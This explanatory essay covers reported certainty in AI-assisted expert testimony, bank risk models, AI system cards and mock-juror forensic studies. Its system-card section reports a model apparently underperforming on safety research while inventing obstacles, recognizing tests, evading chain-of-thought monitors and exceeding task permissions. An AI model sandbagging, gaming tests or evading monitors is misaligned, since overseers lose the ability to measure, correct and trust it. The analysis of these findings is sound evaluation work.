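In *Kohls v. Ellison*, opponents of a Minnesota law against election deepfakes asked a federal court to block it. The state relied partly on a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies technology and misinformation. He had drafted it with GPT-4o and typed "[cite]" where he meant to add references himself, including one to his own article. Law360's *4 Do's And Don'ts For Trial Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2025) recounts that the model filled in the placeholders and he didn't notice.

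A Stanford AI expert's declaration in support of Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes cited two articles that did not exist. Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the whole declaration and refused to accept a corrected one, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion*. She did not object to experts using AI for research, but she wrote that citing fake sources "shatters his credibility with this court", according to Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief* (2025). On the same day, she declined to block the law. Moreno's *8th Circ. Lets Stand Minn. Law Banning Election Deepfakes* (2026) reports that an appeals court left the law in force in February 2026 because one challenger had waited too long and the other had no standing to sue.

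In *Concord v. Anthropic*, a citation gave a real article an invented title and authors. Music publishers had sued Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, and the two sides disagreed about how many of Claude's conversations the company had to hand over as a sample. Olivia Chen, an Anthropic data scientist, proposed a sample with a relative margin of error of 25 percent. In Dukanovic (2025), *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*, one of the company's lawyers explained that she had asked Claude to format a citation from a link to a supporting article. Claude returned the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors. Colleagues opened the link, confirmed that the article supported Chen, and corrected the volume and page numbers, but they overlooked the wrong title.

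The publishers cited *Kohls* and asked the court to strike the whole declaration. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen struck one paragraph, said the error undermined the credibility of the rest, and found it unclear how a manual check could have missed the error, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Partly Strikes Anthropic Expert's Report, Citing AI Error* (2025). Bloomberg Law called the cited article "AI-hallucinated", but it existed and Chen had read it, which justifies a milder response than in *Kohls*.

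Even a perfect citation would have given Chen only limited support. For rare events, the sample needed is roughly

n ≈ 1.96² / (p × ε²)

where p is how often the event occurs and ε is the relative margin of error, at 95 percent confidence. The article recommended a margin between 10 and 50 percent. Moving from one end of that range to the other changes the sample 25-fold, which was also the gap between the two sides' proposals. Anthropic wanted 1 million records, the publishers wanted 25 million and the judge ordered 5 million, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen strikes part of Anthropic's Olivia Chen's declaration* (2025). The choice of 25 percent was therefore Chen's judgment, and the footnote could show only that it was within a wide accepted range.

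In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a dispute over a family trust in a New York surrogate's court, a damages expert used Microsoft's Copilot to cross-check his calculations. The case involved no invented sources, but the expert could not remember what he had typed, say which sources Copilot had used, or explain how it worked. Judge Jonathan Schopf asked Copilot on three court computers what $250,000 invested in a certain index fund in 2004 would have been worth in 2021. He got $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000.

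Those answers differ by only 0.3 percent, which would hardly have changed the damages, but a calculation from a fund's recorded past returns should give the same result each time. All three answers could also be wrong in the same way. Schopf found the expert's damages opinion unreliable. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence and that courts should then hold a hearing on whether scientists generally accept the method used to produce it. His ruling does not bind other courts.

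| Case | Fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| *Kohls* | Two invented articles | Whole declaration excluded, no second attempt |
| *Concord* | Real article, wrong title and authors | One paragraph struck, the rest less credible |
| *Weber* | No record or understanding of the AI's calculations | Damages opinion rejected, duty to disclose |

### Real sources, inflated findings

A summary that overstates a real source is harder to catch than a citation to a book that doesn't exist, because a reader has to compare the summary with the source instead of just searching for the book.

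Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, checked 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles by ten models for three kinds of overgeneralization: dropping the limits on who was studied, turning a past result ("patients improved") into a standing fact ("the drug works"), and turning a finding into a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26 to 73 percent of cases, even when told to be accurate, and that instruction seemed to make the problem worse.

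The researchers also compared the models' summaries with human experts' summaries and found an odds ratio of 4.85 for overgeneralizing. They describe this as nearly five times more likely, which is a little too strong. If the experts overgeneralized in 20 percent of their summaries, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at about 55 percent, less than three times as often. Some of the wording the researchers counted is also ordinary scientific shorthand that a specialist would read correctly but a minister or juror probably wouldn't.

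In that study, newer models tended to do worse than older ones. The newest were ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which their makers have since replaced several times, so the percentages don't describe the tools consultants use now.

### Disclosing AI use

The Australian Department of Finance has rewritten its templates for hiring consultants. Agencies must now say whether they consent to the use of AI. If they consent, bidders must describe which systems they will use, how and to what extent. The winning firm may use only approved systems, and must check their output and keep detailed records. Under similar model clauses, a supplier needs written approval before using AI. Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses* warns that a contract that doesn't mention AI may already let the supplier use it without the agency's knowledge. Newfoundland and Labrador has also changed its contract templates.

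Agencies have a reason to consent. The Australian Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026) tells them that excluding AI could make projects slower and more expensive.

Expert witnesses get similar advice. Mosby (2026), *Why you must verify AI-generated content in your expert report*, published by the Expert Witness Institute, a British professional body, tells experts not to use a tool they don't fully understand, not to assume they will spot errors in their own subject, and to be cautious about citing articles they haven't read. It advises those who hire experts to ask them whether and how they intend to use AI. Provinzino suggested in *Kohls* that a lawyer's duty of reasonable inquiry may now include asking this. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) urges lawyers to review their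 experts' reports as carefully as their own briefs. In U.S. federal court, Rule 702 already requires the side offering an expert to show that the expert's method is reliable.

However, disclosure doesn't show that anybody checked the AI's output. Deloitte could have written, "We used AI to format citations and reviewed its output," which was true by its own account, and the department would have learned nothing about the missing book. A careless firm could make the same statement as easily as a careful one. Disclosure does help readers decide what to check, and Australia's disclosure requirement now makes undisclosed use a breach of contract, which should make it easier to recover money.

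### Checks, records and penalties

A verification statement is more useful when it is specific, for example when a named person confirms having opened every source and found the passage that supports each claim. At ten minutes each, checking Deloitte's 140 references would have taken about 23 hours, a small cost on a A$439,000 contract. The *Concord* lawyers did most of this and still missed a wrong title, so an automated check of titles and authors against a library database is worth adding. To catch inflated findings, the checker also has to compare each summary with the original result, including who was studied and how large the effect was. That takes longer, and a statement confirming only that the sources exist would not cover it.

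Retained prompts would have helped in *Weber*, where nobody could reconstruct the expert's cross-check. In *Concord*, the court ordered the lawyers to preserve everything related to Chen's declaration. Since the same prompt can produce different answers, the record should include the prompt, the output, the date and the model version. Such a record shows how an expert got a number, but checking whether the number is right still requires an independent calculation.

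Penalties have mostly been damaged reputations and lost fees. Overlooking a citation error is not perjury, which requires a deliberate falsehood. Deloitte kept more than three-quarters of its fee. In December 2025 the Australian Department of Finance was reviewing the firm's place on the list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). The department also said that three reports to the Senate had recorded no breaches of the supplier code of conduct, but those reports cover only contracts of A$2 million or more, and Deloitte's contract was smaller.

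Heavier personal liability would give experts a stronger reason to check their reports, but only for errors they expect someone to find. Opposing lawyers now routinely search for fake citations, but few clients or courts compare a summary with the paper it summarizes. An expert worried about a lawsuit would start by checking the references, and might never check whether the report says a drug works when the study found only that some patients improved.

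## What boards and regulators are told: bank risk models and AI safety reports

A client can check a consultant's summary against the original paper, but bank directors can rarely check a risk figure, because the bank's own staff build the model, run it and write the report. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. One of its London traders, Bruno Iksil, had built up positions so large that other traders called him the "London Whale". While the positions were still growing, the bank switched to a new model that roughly halved their reported risk.

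### How JPMorgan's risk figure fell from $132 million to $66 million

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. A bank that reports a one-day, 95 percent VaR of $100 million expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in twenty. The figure doesn't show how large those losses could be.

The portfolio belonged to JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. In January 2012 the office's trades pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit for several days. Late that month the bank replaced the office's model, and the office's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. The traders had not cut their positions. A Senate subcommittee that investigated the losses found that the portfolio's net size tripled in the first quarter, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

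The bank's own task force explained in January 2013 what was wrong with the new model. One spreadsheet had to work out how much certain market rates had moved from one day to the next. Its developer meant to divide each change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided by their sum:

intended: (new − old) / ((new + old) / 2)
actual: (new − old) / (new + old)

If a rate rose from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, the spreadsheet should have calculated a change of 9.5 percent but gave 4.8. It halved every change this way, so the model understated volatility by half. In a simple portfolio, that alone would halve the VaR. The actual portfolio was more complicated, and staff had expected a lower figure because they thought the old model was too conservative, so the mistake may not explain the whole fall in VaR.

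The bank's model reviewers had also noticed that staff pasted data into the spreadsheets by hand, and called the process "error prone" and "not easily scalable". The developer had never built a VaR model before and had asked for help but didn't get it. The reviewers approved the model anyway, after little back-testing (comparing a model's forecasts with what happened later).

More back-testing might have exposed the problem within a quarter. Losses should exceed a correct 95 percent VaR on about three days out of 60. If daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution and the reported VaR is half what it should be, losses will exceed it on about 12 days. But back-testing only works if the daily losses are accurate, and the traders had valued their positions too favorably. The bank later cut its reported profit for that quarter by $459 million.

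### What the chief executive, the regulator and the board heard

In January, staff told chief executive Jamie Dimon that an improved model would soon bring the VaR down, and he emailed his approval of a temporary increase in the bank's limit. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also received notice of the breaches and the coming model. The Senate subcommittee faulted the agency for not following up.

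Investors didn't hear about the change at first. The bank published the office's average VaR for the first quarter twice, using a different model each time:

| When | Chief Investment Office VaR | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Late January, before the switch | $132 million | Old |
| Late January, after the switch | $66 million | New |
| April 13, average for the first quarter | $67 million | New, not mentioned |
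| May 10, average for the same quarter | $129 million | Old, restored |

Someone who saw only the $66 million figure would reasonably conclude that the traders had reduced their risk. The bank had approved the model that produced it, so the figure could mislead without anyone lying. The reader needed a note that the method had changed, with the old model's result beside the new one.

Another of the bank's models, which estimated rare losses over a full year, gave a much higher figure early in 2012, showing that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion. A senior risk manager in the office wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". The final loss was very close to that estimate, partly by luck, because an estimate of rare losses isn't a forecast. Still, when two models give such different estimates, senior managers should hear about both.

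According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, senior managers who learned that spring of problems in how the traders had valued the portfolio did not promptly tell the board's audit committee. In September 2013 the bank admitted violating securities law and agreed to pay $920 million to four regulators in the United States and Britain.

### What supervisors had already asked for

US supervisors had published advice on these failures in April 2011, nine months before the bank switched models. The OCC issued it as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The Federal Reserve issued the same text that day with a cover letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), and bankers know it by the letter's number, SR 11-7.

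Modelers and report users often have different backgrounds and may interpret the same report differently, so the supervisors wanted reports that non-specialists could follow. They recommended giving a range of estimates under different assumptions, which can help a bank "avoid spurious precision". A validation report should open with a summary that includes the model's major limitations and key assumptions. A bank that had to use a model before validating it, for example because it had too little data, should say so in its reports to users and senior managers. Senior managers should regularly report significant model risk to the board.

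Validation had to be independent, which generally meant that the people doing it had neither built nor used the model and had no stake in the result. The broader principle was *effective challenge*, critical analysis by informed people who can get a model changed. The OCC said this depends on incentives, competence and influence. JPMorgan's reviewers were competent enough to see that the spreadsheets were fragile, but the bank used the model despite their criticism.

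The bank also could not rely on the model's users to object. The supervisors had warned that users are less likely to question a result that favors them, and a lower VaR gave the Chief Investment Office more room to trade.

When a bank adjusts a model, it should test both the original and adjusted versions against actual results. If JPMorgan had reported both versions' figures for a quarter, its directors would have seen roughly $129 million beside $67 million. Banks should also record each time somebody overrides a model's output, with the reason, and check whether the overrides improved the results. The Dutch police kept no such record of changes its officers made to a model's output.

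The London Whale case shows that a bank can have both a reporting standard and a review group and still send its chief executive a misleading number.

### The 2026 replacement

On April 17, 2026, the US banking agencies withdrew SR 11-7. Its successor, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps effective challenge and validation but is shorter and less demanding.

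| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Expectations, mostly phrased as "banks should" | Not enforceable; ignoring it brings no supervisory criticism |
| Banks it mainly addresses | All, in proportion to their use of models | Those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Reports to decision makers | Ranges of estimates, in terms they can follow | Users "benefit from" communicating limitations |
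| Spreadsheets | A known source of model risk | Simple arithmetic is outside the definition of a model |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The agencies made the change because a small bank with a few simple models doesn't need the same controls as a large one, and yearly paperwork on a harmless model takes time away from reviewing a dangerous one. Supervisors can still act when poor model management amounts to an unsafe practice or breaks the law. JPMorgan's VaR calculation would still count as a model under the new definition because it applied statistical theory, even though the critical mistake was an arithmetic error in a spreadsheet.

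But the new text gives less support to an employee who wants a report to state a model's limits, even when they are awkward for the bank. In 2011, that employee could point out that supervisors expected the bank to state them. Now the bank can answer that the guidance is optional, and the passages on governance no longer describe what the board should be told.

Generative AI and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, fall outside the guidance because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, the agencies said they planned to ask for public comment on how banks use AI. In the meantime, they expect banks to choose suitable controls themselves. An opinion article in American Banker objected that this leaves bankers to sort out many of the concerns about AI. To learn how such a system behaves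 in testing, a banker usually has to start with the developer's safety report.

### How a test result becomes "low risk"

AI companies publish these reports, often called system cards, when they release a new model. Staff test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and for misconduct, such as breaking out of the limits set for a task. They then compare the results with thresholds that the company usually sets itself. Managers decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards.

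A summary can leave out information about the tests behind it. Suppose testers give a model 40 hacking tasks, with one attempt at each, and it completes six, or 15 percent. The company has decided that 50 percent would be a cause for concern, so it describes the risk as low in the report's summary.

With only 40 tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 30 percent. A reader who sees only "low" doesn't learn this, though it would hardly matter here because the whole interval is below 50 percent.

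The number of attempts matters much more. If the model has a 15 percent chance on each try, and the tries are independent, then ten tries at a task give it a chance of

1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80%

The same model is now far above the threshold. The true figure would be lower, since some tasks are probably beyond the model however often it tries. But a determined hacker will try more than once, and may give the model better tools and instructions than the testers did. Specialists call the effort to bring out a model's full ability *elicitation*. A report that doesn't state how much elicitation the testers did may omit the largest source of doubt.

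The threshold is also a judgment, since nobody has measured whether real harm begins at 50 percent on those 40 tasks. But such judgments don't always favor the company. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in 2026, met its highest cybersecurity threshold, "Critical".

### Zero percent of how many?

In its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described a new test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time when tested without the safeguards OpenAI applies in normal use. Astra did so in "0% of cases".

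The sentence doesn't give the number of cases. Zero in 20 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 14 percent, and zero in 1,000 with a rate of up to 0.3 percent, by the calculation PCAST used for examiners who made no errors. A customer who plans to run the model thousands of times a day would want to know how many cases were tested.

Astra almost certainly did better than its predecessor on this test. A model that overstepped 48 percent of the time would have only about a two-in-a-million chance of getting through even 20 independent attempts without overstepping. The missing number therefore matters mainly to readers who take "0%" to mean "never".

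Developers often check on a model by reading its chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers. In the system card, OpenAI reported that Astra-class models could evade this kind of monitoring under adversarial conditions. It immediately added that the finding came largely from tests in which staff had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions overall. In its separate safety overview, OpenAI said it had seen no evidence of the model hiding its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and inferred that the risk "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks".

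A summary that dropped these qualifications would overstate the danger. But the inference depends on how good the search was, because a search that usually misses hidden reasoning would usually find none even if it were there. OpenAI accepted that it needs ways of checking models that don't depend on the chain of thought. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, reported that Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, told readers he was "deeply worried" by the trend.

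### Tests that models recognize

Astra's reassuring results are also weaker evidence because the model often noticed it was being tested. Transformer reported that Astra mentioned this in its chain of thought much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Since Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models, it may have noticed more often than it mentioned. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, concluded that this awareness undermined its own tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November 2026, reported more signs of it.

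Suppose a model recognizes a share r of its tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves at a rate m in the rest. The rate that testers observe is then

observed rate = (1 − r) × m

This calculation assumes that the model always behaves well in tests it recognizes. If evaluators observe misconduct in 1 percent of tests and the model recognizes 80 percent of them, then its misconduct rate in the rest is 5 percent. If it recognizes every test, they will observe no misconduct, however often it would misbehave otherwise. More tests of the same kind won't help, since 10,000 recognizable tests only measure more precisely how the model behaves when it knows it is being tested.

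The formula assumes the worst about recognized tests. A model may write that a situation looks like a test and then act as it would have anyway. It may also mistake real work for a test, in which case it would behave well there too. Testers therefore have to measure how much recognizing a test changes the model's behavior. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed some of the internal signals linked to recognizing a test, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often. A system card could report the rate of misbehavior with and without this suppression.

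Crime laboratory examiners sometimes spot planted tests too, and laboratories can respond by making their samples more realistic. AI developers can likewise copy tasks from real use, but they are trying to disguise tests from a system that improves with every release.

### A model that did worse work on safety research

Low scores can also mislead. In November 2026 OpenAI published a report on covert underperformance, in which a model does worse work than it can and doesn't admit it. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. The company then gave Astra matched coding tasks, described as safety research in one version and as research to make AI more capable in the other. Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the safety version and about 16 percent in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap.

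The drop accompanied the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some tasks involved, for example, teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI accepted that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. The harm came from the concealment, which OpenAI's monitors mostly missed. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards a model for good results, but the company did not find the exact cause.

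This affects anyone who reads a score as the limit of what a model can do. If OpenAI had run only the safety version, it would have recorded 10 percent for a model that could score 16. It found the difference by running the same tasks under two descriptions, and a report with a single score would not have shown it. The finding came after the launch, when OpenAI had already presented Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The company deserves credit for publishing it, but buyers who had read only the launch material would not have known about it.

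### The resignation of David Robinson

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, so he was an intermediary much like JPMorgan's risk managers. By early October 2026 he had resigned, calling the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

Robinson's criticism is one person's account, and a poor culture doesn't make any particular sentence in a system card false. But he was better placed than almost anyone outside the company to know how it wrote up its findings, a process that readers of the reports can't observe. OpenAI's reply describes the company's intentions, which readers can't check either.

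The banking supervisors' three conditions for effective challenge apply well to people who write AI safety reports: competence, incentive and influence. A safety writer may be competent to see that a summary is too confident, but has less incentive to object when colleagues are waiting to launch a product. The writer's influence over the text also depends on managers who want the launch. An outside reviewer has less at stake in the launch, but usually sees only what the company provides.

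### What Europe, California and outside testers require

The European Union has the most detailed rules on the content of these reports. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter promise to send regulators a report on each of their most capable models. The report must explain how testers ran the evaluations and drew out the model's abilities, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Developers must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the chance that testers failed to bring out everything the model could do, and describe the conditions under which their case for releasing the model would no longer hold.

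California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires much less on this point. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require developers to give the number of trials or describe their elicitation methods, so a company that accurately reported a 0% result without the sample size would probably comply.

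Outside evaluators set their own standards, and some report uncertainty well. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had a 50 percent chance of finishing software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 17 minutes. It also published a 95 percent interval of roughly one to four and a half hours. Apollo followed another useful practice in its warning about Astra by telling readers that a test had stopped being informative.

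| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Must describe it | No rule | Varies |
| Uncertainty | Must explain it and leave a margin | No explicit rule | Often intervals or written caveats |
| Who reads the full report | Regulators; the public may get a summary | The public, with trade secrets removed | The developer, and the public if published |
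| If the report misleads | Possible action under the AI Act | Civil penalty | Loss of reputation |

The EU code comes closest to what banks had under SR 11-7, but the public, including most businesses that buy these models, may see only the summary. Regulators also depend on the company's account of how hard its testers tried. The five samples help because an official can read them and see whether a task was realistic, but five out of several thousand won't reveal a rare failure.

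### The case against error bars

Developers can fairly object that error bars don't capture the most important doubts about a model. In the example of the 40 hacking tasks, the confidence interval extended only to 30 percent, but changing the number of attempts could have moved the result to 80 percent. Printing "15 percent, plus or minus" would have made the report look more careful while drawing attention to the smaller doubt. For an event that has never happened, such as an attack with a weapon that an AI system helped design, there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate.

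Anthropic made a related argument in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy that governs its releases. It described a zone of ambiguity in which a model seems close to a threshold but tests don't establish whether it has crossed it, and said evaluation science was not developed enough to settle such cases. Managers still have to decide, so they weigh the tests alongside expert opinion and experience with earlier models.

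Regulators already accept some risk reporting without numbers. In 2011 the OCC acknowledged that banks can sometimes make only a qualitative assessment of a model's uncertainty, and the EU code lets AI developers express risk estimates in words. JPMorgan's $66 million risk estimate also shows that a precise number can be wrong.

But the argument justifies leaving out a made-up probability, not the number of trials, the number of attempts per task or the share of tests that the model recognized, all of which the developer already knows or can estimate. Companies that describe a judgment as cautious could also follow what supervisors asked of banks in 2011, which was to define and measure the caution and tell the model's users what it amounted to.

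A report can give the basis for a judgment along with the judgment itself. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, but its automated tests had become too easy to answer this. It surveyed 16 of its staff, and none thought the model could do so within three months, even with better tools. The system card also disclosed that their estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30 to 700 percent. The respondents worked for the company that sells the model, so they were not independent, and such a wide range suggests they were guessing or measuring different things. Because the card disclosed who was surveyed and how much their estimates varied, a regulator can judge how much weight to give the conclusion.

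## Experiments on how jurors and policy readers interpret reported certainty

The bank supervisors who asked for ranges and statements of limitations in 2011 assumed that these would help directors weigh a model's output. Researchers have tested such assumptions mainly on mock jurors, who read or watch an invented case and then vote or rate the evidence. In most of these experiments, changing the words used to describe a forensic match did not change people's conclusions. Telling them about errors or presenting an opposing expert often did, though people could discount the evidence too much or too little.

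### Fingerprint matches in stronger and weaker words

Garrett and Mitchell (2013), in *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence*, gave 1,252 online participants a short account of a store robbery by a masked man. One group read nothing about fingerprints, and 15 other groups each read a different version of a fingerprint examiner's testimony. Participants rated how likely it was that the defendant was the robber, from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely), with 4 meaning even chances.

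| What the examiner said | Average rating | Estimated chance that the defendant left the print |
|---|---|---|
| No fingerprint evidence | 3.16 | Not asked |
| The print matched | 4.54 | 64% |
| Same source; the chance of two people sharing a print is 1 in 10⁸⁶ | 4.57 | 67% |
| Identified as the defendant's, but possibly someone else's | 3.50 | 49% |
| Cannot exclude the defendant | 3.56 | 50% |
| Inconclusive | 3.03 | 38% |
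| Excluded the defendant | 3.06 | 42% |

The claim about 1 in 10⁸⁶ made no measurable difference, perhaps because 93 percent of participants already believed that everyone's fingerprints are unique. But even after reading that the examiner had found a match, they put the chance that the defendant had left the print at only 64 percent on average.

When the examiner conceded that the print could be someone else's, the rating was not significantly higher than with no fingerprint evidence. That rating gave the match too little weight. Even at PCAST's upper bound of one false identification in 18, examiners declare a match far more often when the print is the suspect's than when it isn't. Testimony that the print was not the defendant's didn't help the defendant, which is understandable because any customer can leave a print in a store.

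Participants pointed out that the defendant might have been a customer, so for a second experiment, with 689 Americans, the researchers moved the print to the robber's gun. The average guilt rating was 5.41 when the examiner said he had never made a mistake and the chance of error was "infinitesimal", 4.91 when he said that examiners sometimes make mistakes and that the defendant might not be the source, and 3.30 when there was no fingerprint evidence. Calling another source a "practical impossibility" made people slightly more confident in their ratings but didn't change the ratings.

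Neither experiment asked for a verdict, so they show only that ratings changed. The examiner also gave no error rate, and a listener who hears only that examiners sometimes make mistakes can't tell whether that means 1 in 604 or 1 in 24, the rates in the two fingerprint studies that PCAST relied on.

A separate experiment, *Certainty & Uncertainty in Reporting Fingerprint Evidence*, had similar results. People gave less weight to a weaker, scientifically supportable conclusion, but when statements named the defendant as the source, they gave very strong wording no more weight than milder wording. Cross-examination about the weaknesses of fingerprint evidence had no effect.

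Listeners can rank phrases differently from experts. Garrett and Mitchell describe an experiment by McQuiston-Surrett and Saks in which a dentist testified about a bite mark. People found "matched" and "consistent with" more persuasive than "probable" or "reasonable scientific certainty", although experts consider the last two stronger conclusions.

### Judges' limits on firearms testimony

Judges who doubt firearms comparison often let the examiner testify in milder terms. In *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony*, Garrett, Scurich and Crozier (2020) tested wording that examiners use, government bodies recommend or judges have ordered. In the first of two experiments, 1,420 people read about a criminal case with one of seven examiner conclusions and gave a verdict. According to a summary by the Center for Statistics and Applications in Forensic Evidence, a US research center,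 declaring a match tripled the rate of guilty verdicts compared with an inconclusive result, however the examiner phrased it, except that "cannot be excluded" only doubled the rate. In the second experiment, with 1,260 people, cross-examining the examiner made no difference.

Maryland's highest court chose another phrase in 2023, "consistent with". When Garrett, Scurich and Faigman tested it, people treated it like an identification. An Illinois judge gave the figures in a July 2025 ruling, *State v. Kimberley*, which Stetson University's *Words Count* (2025) quotes:

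| Examiner's conclusion | Guilty votes |
|---|---|
| Identification | 47.3% |
| "Consistent with" the defendant's gun | 47.6% |
| "Cannot exclude" the defendant's gun | 32.7% |

The judge cited this result and the lack of a conclusive error rate in barring the examiner's identification altogether. The state could still show that the cartridge cases were all .40 caliber.

Of the limits that judges have tried placing on examiners' testimony, only "cannot exclude" has reduced convictions. Whether it brings jurors closer to giving the evidence the weight it deserves depends on how accurate the examiner's method is, which jurors can't learn from the phrase. If a juror starts at a 10 percent chance that the defendant's gun fired the bullet, the likelihood ratio of 177 from the study by Guyll and colleagues raises the chance to 95 percent. A ratio of 5, which a much higher error rate would imply,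 raises it only to 36 percent.

Cautious language that lowers convictions can lead jurors to acquit a guilty defendant despite strong evidence. CSAFE sees no downside to cautious language, because it at least prevents examiners from overstating their findings, but this is true only of phrases that jurors treat the same way as a reported match.

### Error rates in the judge's instructions

In *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020) asked 897 people for verdicts in a robbery case with one piece of forensic evidence. The evidence was a fingerprint or voice comparison, which the expert reported as either a categorical identification or a likelihood ratio. The judge's instructions were either generic or included an error rate.

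Reporting the error rate for fingerprints reduced guilty votes, with an odds ratio of 0.32. At that ratio, if 60 percent of people would have convicted without the error rate, about 32 percent would convict with it. Reporting the error rate had no such effect for voice comparison, which people already distrusted. The error rate therefore made the most difference where people probably trusted the method too much. But people also gave less weight to a voice comparison than to a fingerprint when the expert reported the same likelihood ratio for both, so a newer and better method could get too little weight.

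According to CSAFE's summary of the experiment, the instruction did not reduce guilty verdicts when the fingerprint expert gave a likelihood ratio. Jurors may have thought the ratio already accounted for mistakes, though such ratios usually don't.

An instruction that describes a method's limits without a number may have less effect than one that gives a number. McQuiston-Surrett and Saks tested this kind of instruction with hair comparison, and neither the judge's explanation nor cross-examination changed how likely people thought it was that the hair came from the defendant. This suggests that FBI hair testimony would have been hard to correct in court, even with a judge who understood the method's limits.

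### Showing jurors how the examiners did on a test

In a 1995 experiment by Koehler and colleagues, people read in a single sentence that the chance of a laboratory error was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50, and the figure had no effect on their verdicts. In *Diagnostic information produces better calibrated judgments about forensic comparison evidence than likelihood ratios* (2022), Ribeiro, McKimmie and Tangen thought people might need to know where an error rate comes from.

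In one study, 738 participants, nearly all in England, read about a murder and a fingerprint on the victim's windowsill. Some were given a likelihood ratio, which ranged from 5 to more than half a million. Others were given examiners' score on a test with 100 matching and 100 non-matching pairs of prints. The reported score ranged from 50 percent correct, no better than chance, to 99 percent. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that the print belonged to the defendant. These ratings rose with the strength of the evidence in both groups, but far more steeply among those given the test score. Ratings of guilt rose only in that group.

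The second experiment, with 499 people, combined the two formats:

| Test accuracy | Average rating that the print was the defendant's |
|---|---|
| 63% | 65 |
| 99% | 89 |
| None given, only a likelihood ratio of 5.5 million | 84 |

Adding the 5.5 million to the test results made no significant difference to these ratings. Ignoring it was right when the examiners did badly. If they wrongly match prints about 37 percent of the time, this ratio can't exceed about 2.7, whatever number the expert reports, under the formula that limits a DNA ratio when laboratories mix up samples.

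The participants may just have repeated the percentage they had read. A rating of 65 after "63 percent accurate" is about right only for someone who began at even odds, and it is much too high for a defendant with no other evidence against him. The experiments show that people notice the difference between good and bad examiners when they see test results, but not that people combine those results correctly with the rest of a case. The article's main analysis also covers ratings rather than verdicts.

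Laboratories that run blind tests can now supply the results for their own examiners. CSAFE's *Juror Appraisals of Forensic Science Evidence* (2020) describes two experiments, with 1,398 and 1,420 people, on how an examiner's blind-test score affects jurors. According to Forensic Resources, the researchers concluded that testing programs do not prejudice jurors. That should reassure laboratories that fear the results would hurt them in court.

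### When the defense has its own expert

An opposing expert changed verdicts more than any choice of wording. Mitchell and Garrett gave 1,716 jury-eligible adults a mock robbery trial, and CSAFE reports how many voted to convict:

| Fingerprint experts | Voted to convict |
|---|---|
| Prosecution's only | 76% |
| Defense expert explains the general risk of error | 58% |
| Defense expert calls the print unsuitable for comparison | 38% |
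| Defense expert excludes the defendant | 32% |

In *The Impact of Defense Experts on Juror Perceptions of Firearms Examination Testimony*, Garrett, Gutierrez and Scurich found that most people would convict in a gun case on the firearms examiner's unanswered testimony, but significantly fewer would when the defense called an expert.

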